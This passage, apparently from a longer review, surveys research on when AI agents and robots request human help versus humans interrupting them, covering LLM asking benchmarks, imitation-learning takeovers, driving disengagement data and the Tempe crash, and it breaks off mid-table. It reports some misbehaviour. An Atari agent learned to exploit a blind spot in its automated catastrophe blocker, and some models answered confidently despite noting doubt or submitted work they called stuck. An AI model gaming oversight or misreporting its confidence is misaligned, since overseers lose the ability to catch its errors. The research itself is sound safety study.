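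The method doesn't detect the change because q was fixed in advance, so someone has to realize that the old examples no longer apply. If the manager then marked nine new examples in accounts and half had a score of 0.98, q would rise to 0.98. The agent would keep any option with a probability of at least 0.02, and it would ask.

Even if conditions stay the same, the guarantee covers only the average across all cases. With ε at 0.15, the robot could fail every time in a kind of situation that makes up 5% of cases and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't give the error rate when the robot acts alone. In the kitchen, out of every 100 trials, the robot acted alone in 33 and had a wrong plan in 13, and all 13 wrong plans could have been among those 33. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the human answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes everything relevant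 in the room.

### Predicted and actual success

A language-model agent can also estimate its own chance of success, and a designer could have it ask for help when the estimate is low. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested these estimates on 100 programming tasks. The last two columns below give the chance that a model rates a task it will complete above one it will fail. Random guessing would give 0.5.

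| Model | Predicted success, after reviewing the patch | Actual success | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

A designer could easily correct overconfidence alone by raising the threshold for asking. Poor ranking is a worse problem because, at a ranking score of 0.5, an agent that asks more often catches failures and interrupts successes at the same rate, much like the agent that asked at random in CoinRun. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so an agent that asked only when its estimate was below 70% would have missed most of its failures.

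The models became less confident as they worked. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have asked near the end of most tasks, whether they succeeded or failed.

Telling the models to look for bugs, instead of checking whether the patch was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed patches that they gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad patches, so raising the threshold would have had the same effect. Asking a different model for a second opinion would not have helped much, because all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks before the work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions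 were right.

### Withholding information the agent needs

Other benchmarks remove information from a task and score whether the agent asks for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps into each of 300 database and software tasks. One task has the agent count "quick pit stops" in a racing database but doesn't define "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who answers only questions about the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where an agent had three attempts to pass.

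| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps, and the best pass rate was 9%. Pass rates are low partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. For example, an agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only 13% of the time.

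Many of the gaps become visible only once the work is under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. So an agent can't ask all its questions at the start, but it may also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

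Newer models still ask too little. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, gave seven of them everyday jobs on a simulated iPhone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent can find the restaurant in the user's history but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required operations but completed only 48% of the tasks correctly, and it asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 11%. Between 60% and 77% of the models' questions were useful. When Ning and colleagues added a separate phase for questions, the models asked for more of the missing details and completed more tasks correctly, but a smaller share of their questions were useful.

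*PersonaCUABench* (2026) used simulated users of different kinds to evaluate several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest in these tests. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already stated.

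### Whether the answer would change anything

An agent may fill many gaps and still miss the one that matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how much each missing fact is worth. Their agents plan deliveries, staff rotas and similar jobs, while a person or a simulated operator knows facts that are not in the records. The value of a fact is

Δ = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true),

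where the loss is 1 for a plan that can't be carried out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Δ is therefore the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't find out. If the same plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the agent has no need to ask.

In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 is due back by 11:40 in the records, but today it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, the 10:00 deadline has a Δ of 0.35. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important, but it has a Δ of 0 because it doesn't change the best plan.

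Tang and colleagues paired facts that mattered to a task with similar facts that didn't. Four leading models found 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to ask about. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

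People caught many of these errors afterwards. In a separate test with 19 human operators, 33% of one model's first plans were impossible. After the operators rejected plans and the model revised them, fewer than 8% were impossible. The operators could catch the errors because they saw each plan before anyone acted on it.

Real people are also less helpful than simulated ones. After a wrong plan, the human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An answer can also do harm. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed.

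### Doubt that does not lead to a question

The CoinRun agent could not ask about the coin because nothing in it represented the coin. Language models, by contrast, sometimes detect that information is missing but continue anyway. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. A model passes if it says it doesn't know, points out the problem or asks for the missing detail.

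The models did well on questions that nobody can answer yet but struggled with missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, where they were otherwise more accurate. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards confident answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped, though they doubt it fixes the underlying problem.

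These models are old, but later work found the same pattern. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information, and some answered even after recognizing that information was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, even when their answers don't state it. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

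Agents also seem less cautious when they act than when they judge. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) first showed ten models proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file from the Downloads folder, and had them decide whether to act or ask the user. The models then had to do the same tasks, and all ten asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The second test also left out the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the drop.

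In the judging test, the models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the three human annotators would have held back. They held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most annotators would have acted. With explicit written rules about when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. Rules are therefore much more reliable than the agent's own judgment in cases that designers can foresee.

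### Missing information and false beliefs

If the manager tells the tidying agent to use the new naming scheme, the agent has an obvious reason to ask when it can't find one, but not when it mistakes last year's scheme for the new one. HiL-Bench contains both kinds of failure. Claude often noticed that something was missing, but the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. On database tasks, 73% to 93% of their tool errors were calls to the right tool with the wrong inputs. Giving these models a way to ask made little difference because they rarely saw a reason to use it.

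A false belief can also grow stronger during a long task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make an assumption early, reuse it for many steps and read later results as confirmation. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, about two thirds of the hidden facts change a number or make something unavailable. An agent that trusts the recorded return time of 11:40 sees a complete and consistent record, so it has no missing value to ask about.

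Missing information isn't always easy to notice, though. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models that control robots declined 41% of instructions that referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 3% of those that could refer to more than one object. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a test in which search agents detected factual errors more easily than ambiguous names. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description in HiL-Bench, its recall fell least for contradictions. Agents seem to notice a problem more easily when something they see conflicts with their current plan, such as on-screen evidence against a false belief. They can easily miss an ambiguity when one reading seems natural.

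### Training agents to ask

Since some agents register a gap without asking about it, training might help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Leaving that last part aside, a question pays off on average if

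0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0,

where p is the chance that it is about a real gap. The model therefore gains by asking whenever p is above 25%, and a designer who wanted fewer needless questions could raise the penalty.

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps in 30 new tasks, wasted fewer questions, and completed more of the tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing doubts it can't resolve alone. The evidence for that is limited because the same team built both sets of tasks in the same way, with the same kinds of gaps and the same simulated person answering questions.

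Other training methods differ in what they reward. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards agents for asking good questions as well as for completing the task, because rewarding the outcome alone may not teach them when to ask. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models write at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and that rewarding shorter reasoning makes them abstain more reliably. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing instead of assuming.

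However, trainers can reward a question about a gap only if they know the gap exists. People wrote all 1,131 gaps in HiL-Bench. If nobody building the training tasks thinks of a billing program that reads a folder every night, the agent gets no practice asking about one. It can then learn to ask only if the skill carries over from the gaps people did think of.

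## Experiments comparing robot-chosen and human-chosen interventions

An agent can also get practice with problems that nobody planned for if a person takes over when it goes wrong and it learns from what they do. Researchers often train robots this way, using a method called interactive imitation learning. In behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a robot learns to copy a person's demonstrations of a task. When the robot then makes a small error, it ends up in a situation the person never demonstrated and makes a bigger error. In interactive imitation learning, the robot attempts the task while a person stands by, and it trains on what the person does during each takeover as well as on the original demonstrations.

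In a robot-gated method, the robot decides when the person takes over, so every takeover begins with a help request, whereas in a human-gated method the person decides and interrupts the robot. Researchers can directly test who should start the takeover by running both methods with the same robot, task and person.

### HG-DAgger: the human decides

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known human-gated method. It modifies DAgger, an older method in which a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the person or the robot is in control. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer badly under these conditions because the car seems to respond late. In HG-DAgger, the person takes over when they judge that the robot has entered an unsafe situation, steers back to safety without interference, and then returns control.

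Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. After training with HG-DAgger, the car had no collisions and never left the road. With DAgger it had one collision and left the road once, and with behavior cloning it had one collision and left the road six times. Each test covered only about a kilometer, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

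The robot in this experiment was a group of neural networks, and its doubt was how much their outputs disagreed. Kelly and colleagues logged the doubt whenever the person took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the robot hit other cars about 7.5 times per kilometer when it started in situations where its doubt was above the threshold, and 0.6 times when it started below it. Doubt was therefore a good guide to danger, though 0.6 collisions per kilometer is still far from safe.

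Kelly and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable wherever the person can't recognize danger and react quickly.

### ThriftyDAgger: the robot decides

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot decide instead. It asks for help in situation s if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s) > β.

Novelty is the disagreement among five neural networks, much like the doubt in HG-DAgger. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimate of its chance of finishing the task, with later success counting for slightly less. The two signals cover different problems. For example, a robot placing a ring over a peg has seen the top of the peg in every demonstration, so the situation isn't novel, but it is risky because a slight misalignment there can wedge the ring.

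The person sets a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the robot sets the novelty threshold δ so that only 1% of the situations it has visited score higher, and sets the risk threshold β in the same way. In the ring task, novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Because the budget controls how often the robot asks, the robot may ask less often than the task requires.

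Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger and two older robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. In the two older methods, the robot asks for help when it predicts that the person would act differently. They trained each method for 10,000 steps on the ring task with one simulated robot.

| Method | Who starts the takeover | Human actions during takeovers | Success without help after training |
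|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1,705 | 57% |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 996 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger's robot did best, but it had 2.4 times as many human actions to learn from as HG-DAgger's, because its takeovers lasted longer. The extra data doesn't fully explain the result, since a version without the novelty signal also collected more human actions than HG-DAgger (2,555) but succeeded only 49% of the time. The two methods performed about equally on two other tasks. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts at stacking blocks, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, and in 12 of 15 attempts at routing a cable with a real surgical robot, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger.

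### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues also ran a study in which ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. The participants were 18 to 37 years old, and some had no experience with robotics or AI. Each tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

With the robot-gated methods, participants played Concentration, a memory game in which players look for matching pairs among face-down cards. When a robot needed help, a chime sounded and the participant switched screens to steer it. Robots that asked at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants played no game. They watched all three robots continuously and took over whenever they thought it would help. The averages per participant follow.

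| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with HG-DAgger, and participants also had time to play a game. In a survey afterwards, participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than the other two methods. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once. SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game, often for situations very similar to ones they had just dealt with.

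But the study doesn't show that requests are better than interruptions in general. LazyDAgger's and SafeDAgger's robots also decided when to ask for help, but LazyDAgger's completed no more tasks than robots that a human monitored, and SafeDAgger's completed fewer. A robot that asks at the wrong moments can therefore do worse than one monitored by a person with too much to watch.

The number of robots probably matters too. A participant who took over one robot in the HG-DAgger condition could no longer pay full attention to the other two, which kept running. A robot that has asked for help stops and waits, so it can't make its situation worse. This advantage would mostly disappear if each person supervised only one robot.

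### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticize methods that rely on disagreement between networks. In one of their simulated drives, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert judged that a takeover was necessary, but the robot didn't ask for help because its uncertainty stayed below the threshold. In another, the robot asked for help on a curve it could already handle. Networks that learn from the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

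The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns when to ask for help from an expert's takeovers. The expert watches the robot's first two runs and takes over when necessary. The robot then learns to assign a score of −1 to the expert's action and +1 to its own action if the two differed too much. Further training spreads high scores back to the moments before an error, so that the robot can ask before the error happens. The robot asks when its score is higher than 95% of its scores in situations it has already handled alone.

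Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's involvement. PVP is another human-gated method.

| Method | Who starts the takeover | Steps under expert control | Total training steps | Driving success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Human | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Human | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

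The expert's success rate was 84%. In a second task, finding a way through a series of rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time, ThriftyDAgger 42%, PVP 34% and HG-DAgger 20%.

These figures depend on how Cai and colleagues count effort. A step the expert only watches uses as much of the budget as one the expert steers, so the human-gated robots had only 2,000 steps of practice. This is reasonable if the expert's attention is the scarce resource, but the figures don't show that AIM chose better moments for takeovers than a human watcher would. When Cai and colleagues trained new robots only on the recorded expert actions, the robots trained on AIM's recordings and those trained on PVP's worked about equally well.

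The expert was also a neural network, and no people took part. In the human-gated runs, it took over as soon as the robot's action differed from its own by more than a set amount. The experiment therefore leaves out lapses in attention and slow reactions, which are most of what makes interruption difficult.

A robot that learns from a human watcher when to ask for help will also learn the watcher's oversights. If the office manager sees the tidying agent move the invoices folder and does nothing, or would have moved it too, the agent gets no example of a move it should have asked about.

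### Larger robot models

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared robot-chosen and human-chosen interventions on three such models. The robot monitors the model's internal features just before the model turns them into movements, and asks for help when they differ too much from those in successful demonstrations.

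The robot also learns from each takeover whether it asked for help at the right time. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the robot lowers its threshold. If the robot would have done what the expert did, the request came too early, so it raises the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of expert actions to train on. The robot trained with TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. On π0.5, the model they tested on all 11 tasks, TimelyDAgger averaged 70%, compared with 46% for the human-gated method and 46% for training on complete demonstrations.

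In these simulations, however, a fixed rule stood in for the human and took over only after it detected a failure. The simulations therefore compared early requests with late interruptions, and a person who saw trouble coming might have done better. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the moment of takeover in a drawer-opening task, the robot's later success rate rose from 42% if the expert took over immediately to 78% if the expert waited until step 80. Experts who take over too early demonstrate things the robot can already do, but if they wait too long, they spend the time repairing the damage.

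The same pattern appeared with a real robot that had to plug a cable into a board in an unfamiliar position. TimelyDAgger came first and the human-gated method second. After a late takeover, the expert had to realign the connector and try again, which used up actions that could have shown the robot how to insert it properly.

Other systems combine the triggers or add new ones. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot arm that hands over the fine work either when the user steps in or when the system detects that the arm is about to handle an object. The automatic trigger depends on the stage of the task, not the robot's uncertainty, so it resembles a fixed approval step. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a separate AI agent decides when to take over and makes the correction, and a human can still take over as a backup. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty about each small piece of its output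 to trigger requests for help, and finds that this suits long sequences of actions better than conformal prediction does.

### How long a person would have to watch

Designers want to replace the human watcher mainly because watching takes so long. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) estimated how long it takes in *Trial without Error*, several years before most of these methods existed. A person watched an agent learn three Atari games and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe, such as shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

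In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the system reduced deaths from 50 to 1 in every 10,000 frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker failed because it didn't detect the danger in the top right corner of the screen. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and after 16 million frames it learned to wait in that corner for its enemy to kill it. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels, and the retrained blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths. An automated watcher can therefore miss dangers too, and an agent that gains from a forbidden action may find these gaps by trial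 and error.

Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time needed to train a blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time the person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. For Pong, this gives

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, the person would have needed about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimated time is at least a year.

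As the agent improves, a person has to watch it for longer to catch each error. This is true even if the person never loses concentration, and drivers who supervise automated cars often do lose it. But ending supervision may not be safe. An agent that had learned Pong under supervision still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 games, because it periodically forgot what it had learned.

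Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it asks for help. They point out that the rule for asking must then have no false negatives. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action or make sure the person is watching. The proofs about asking also depend on such a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

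### When the human has blind spots too

Most of these studies assume that the person knows what to do after taking over. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, drop this assumption. In their driving task, the agent learned in a simulator without ambulances, so it ignores the features that distinguish them from other vehicles. The human recognizes ambulances but makes systematic errors near trucks. Neither knows about their own blind spot, so requests for help and interruptions are both unreliable, and a learned rule decides who drives.

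The rule comes from comparing what the agent and the human do.

1. The system learns to predict the human's actions from recorded demonstrations. It looks for features that improve these predictions but that the agent ignores, such as the presence of an ambulance.
2. If the agent and the human would act differently in a demonstrated situation, and one of these features is present, the system marks the situation as a blind spot of the agent. If none is present, it assumes that the human made a mistake.
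3. In the simulator, which the agent has mastered, the system marks a situation as a blind spot of the human if the human's predicted action is much worse than the agent's.
4. From these examples, the system learns to estimate the chance that a new situation is a blind spot for each of them. The one with the lower chance takes control.

In the driving task and in a game of catching falling fruit, this rule did almost as well as the best possible division of control, and much better than the agent or the human alone. A computer program again simulated the human.

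The system catches a kind of error that the agent's uncertainty would not reveal, but only because the demonstrations include ambulances and the agent's sensors can detect them.

Looking only for unfamiliar features would not have worked. The trees were all green in the simulator and all red outside it. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues skipped the step that picks out relevant features, the system treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

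The method also assumes that the agent and the human never share a blind spot. Suppose a fifth of the simulator situations are blind spots for the human, and a fifth of the demonstrated situations are blind spots for the agent. The system then estimates that in the real world, one situation in six is a blind spot for the human, another one in six is a blind spot for the agent, and both can handle the remaining two thirds. These shares add up to 1, which leaves no share for situations that neither can handle. In the file store, where neither the agent nor the office manager knows about the billing program, the rule would still put one of them in charge of the invoices folder.

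Even without a blind spot, some people's help is more useful than others'. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot to account for this. The robot learns from past missions how much progress it makes alone and how much after a person steps in, and it asks for help when that help is likely to be worth having. In simulations and a study with real participants, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. Novices benefited most, and experts did no worse.

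### Counting the errors that each trigger missed

To find out whether requests and interruptions catch different errors, researchers would have to record, for each error, whether the robot asked for help and whether a person watching would have stepped in. None of the studies by Kelly, Hoque, Cai, Zhao and their colleagues reports such a count. When the car turned suddenly in Cai and colleagues' study, the expert caught an error that the robot's uncertainty did not reveal, but this is a single example.

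The training records in Hoque and colleagues' study come closest to a direct comparison. When a person watched one robot and decided when to intervene (HG-DAgger), 227 of 228 attempts across the three tasks succeeded. When the robot requested help (ThriftyDAgger), 206 of 227 did. The 21 failures suggest that the robot didn't request help with some problems that a watcher would have caught. However, the two methods ran separately, and attempts that ran out of time also counted as failures, so some of the 21 may have had other causes.

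After training, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded at the ring task in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts when it could ask for help, so it asked when it needed help to succeed. LazyDAgger's robot succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts alone and in only 11 of 20 when it could ask for help. In the other nine, it either didn't ask when it needed to or didn't get enough help to finish.

Kelly and colleagues set their threshold at the robot's average logged doubt over a set of takeovers, so unless all the values were identical, its doubt was below the threshold at some of them. A robot that asked for help only above that threshold would not have asked at those moments, though its doubt might have risen a second later. Comparing the doubt at each takeover with the threshold would have given a rough count of the errors that only the human caught, but Kelly and colleagues used the log only to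 set the threshold.

*Body and Soul* (2026) does match errors one by one, though its supervisor is an AI model, Astra, that watches a robot controlled by another model, Xiaomi. Alone, the robot failed in 85 scenes. With Astra supervising, it succeeded in 37 of them, but it also failed in 11 scenes that it had completed alone. In three of these, Astra's corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. In another, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Studies of interruptions should therefore count the errors they cause as well as the ones they catch. This comparison is between supervision and no supervision, so it doesn't show how many of the 37 failures the robot could have prevented by asking for help.

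Chernova and Veloso's study is still the clearest evidence that robot requests and human corrections complement each other. Their agent kept clipping cars when the teacher could only answer its requests, and stopped once the teacher could also correct it. Most later studies compare the two against each other, measuring how well the robot learns and how much work the person does.

The tasks in these experiments also make interruption look easier than it often is. A wedged ring is visible on the screen, and the person can lift it off and try again. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could recognize and prevent at the last moment. By contrast, an agent that gives the whole office access to salary records may look as if it is doing its job, and staff who have read the records will still know the salaries after their access is revoked.

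In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), every participant watches the same recorded robot run, with failures planted at known times, until they decide to step in. If researchers also logged the robot's uncertainty during the recording, they could count how many failures were caught by both the robot and the participant, by only the robot, by only the participant, or by neither.

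## Records of driving and of software agents in use

Unlike researchers who plant failures in a recording, people who test automated cars on public roads don't know when a failure will begin, and they have to notice it while the car is moving. Since 2014, California has required companies to report disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a person takes over. The California Code of Regulations requires each report to name the party that started the disengagement. A disengagement started by the car resembles a help request, while one started by the driver is an interruption.

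### Who ends automated driving

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analyzed two years of these reports for the US Department of Transportation in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 8,216 | 6,562 |
| Started by the car | 937 | 1,087 |
| Started by the driver | 7,279 | 5,495 |
| Driver's share | 89% | 84% |

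Drivers started about six disengagements for every one that a car started. Companies told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt, so many of these interruptions may have happened when the car was driving safely, and the ratio doesn't measure how many more errors drivers caught. A driver may also take over before the car can request a handover. If the car would have made that request two seconds later, the report shows only the driver's interruption.

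A car may also hand over control because a sensor has failed rather than because it is uncertain about the road. Khan and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. The study attributed 69% of them to limits in the car's abilities, such as missing an object or predicting its path wrongly, and 14% to hardware or software faults. In another 8%, the car correctly handed over by itself without creating a hazard.

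A car can often detect a fault such as a dead sensor because the data stops arriving, but when it mispredicts a cyclist's path, its picture of the road may be complete and still wrong. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, wrong predictions about other road users were the most common problem, at about 24% of the cases with a known cause. Some of these were probably high-confidence errors that only the driver could catch, but we can't tell the car's confidence level from the cause alone.

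Comparing companies is harder still, because each one decides what counts as a reportable disengagement. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and leaves out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. A company that reports every cautious takeover will seem to have a worse car than Waymo's even if the two cars drive identically. (If Waymo published the cases it leaves out, they would show how many of its drivers' interruptions were needless.)

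A single company can also dominate the totals. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports. The driver's share of disengagements at the other 22 companies could be anywhere from 58%, if drivers started all of Apple's disengagements, to 100%, if all 937 disengagements started by cars were Apple's.

An earlier analysis, covering September 2014 to November 2018, put the driver's share at 75%. However, it used only 5,731 of nearly 160,000 disengagements. It excluded about 147,000 from two companies because those companies had given "operator takeover" as the cause of every disengagement their drivers started.

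In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV announced that test cars had covered more than 9 million miles in a year and cautioned against using the reports to compare companies. It proposed replacing the reports with other measures, including crashes, traffic violations and hard braking. Braking would count if it cut the car's speed by at least 3 meters per second, with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking is probably better evidence of danger than a cautious takeover. But none of the announced measures records who ended automated driving, so the new data would reveal less about requests for help and human interruptions.

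### How attention fades

A takeover enters the records only if the car or the driver noticed a reason for it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested how well people keep noticing hazards by having them watch the road in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. By the end, participants reacted more slowly and detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so the decline wasn't simply a result of having too little to do.

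A 30% fall in detections can more than double the share of hazards missed. A person who catches 80% of hazards at the start would catch 56% by the end, so they would miss 44% instead of 20%.

Help requests may keep a person more alert. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people each drove a simulated city commute five times over about two weeks. In one study, the automated system drove reliably. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit, asked the driver to take over and switched off four seconds later. Both groups also experienced failures in which the system gave no warning and still appeared to be working.

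Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the announced limits kept drivers' trust realistic, kept them watching the road and made them better at stepping in. The announcements could instead have taught drivers to wait for a warning rather than watch the road. Still, the drivers made what Nkusi and colleagues call an alarming number of critical responses to the failures, even though cameras tracked their eyes and the system warned them if they looked away for too long. Each group consisted of different people, so some of the difference between groups may not be due to the requests.

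If the same holds for software, how often an agent asks for help affects when humans interrupt it. The office manager might get better at catching the errors an agent doesn't ask about if it asks a question now and then, and might stop checking its work if it goes weeks without asking one.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. These are the main events from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*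 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside its path | Looking down |
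| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
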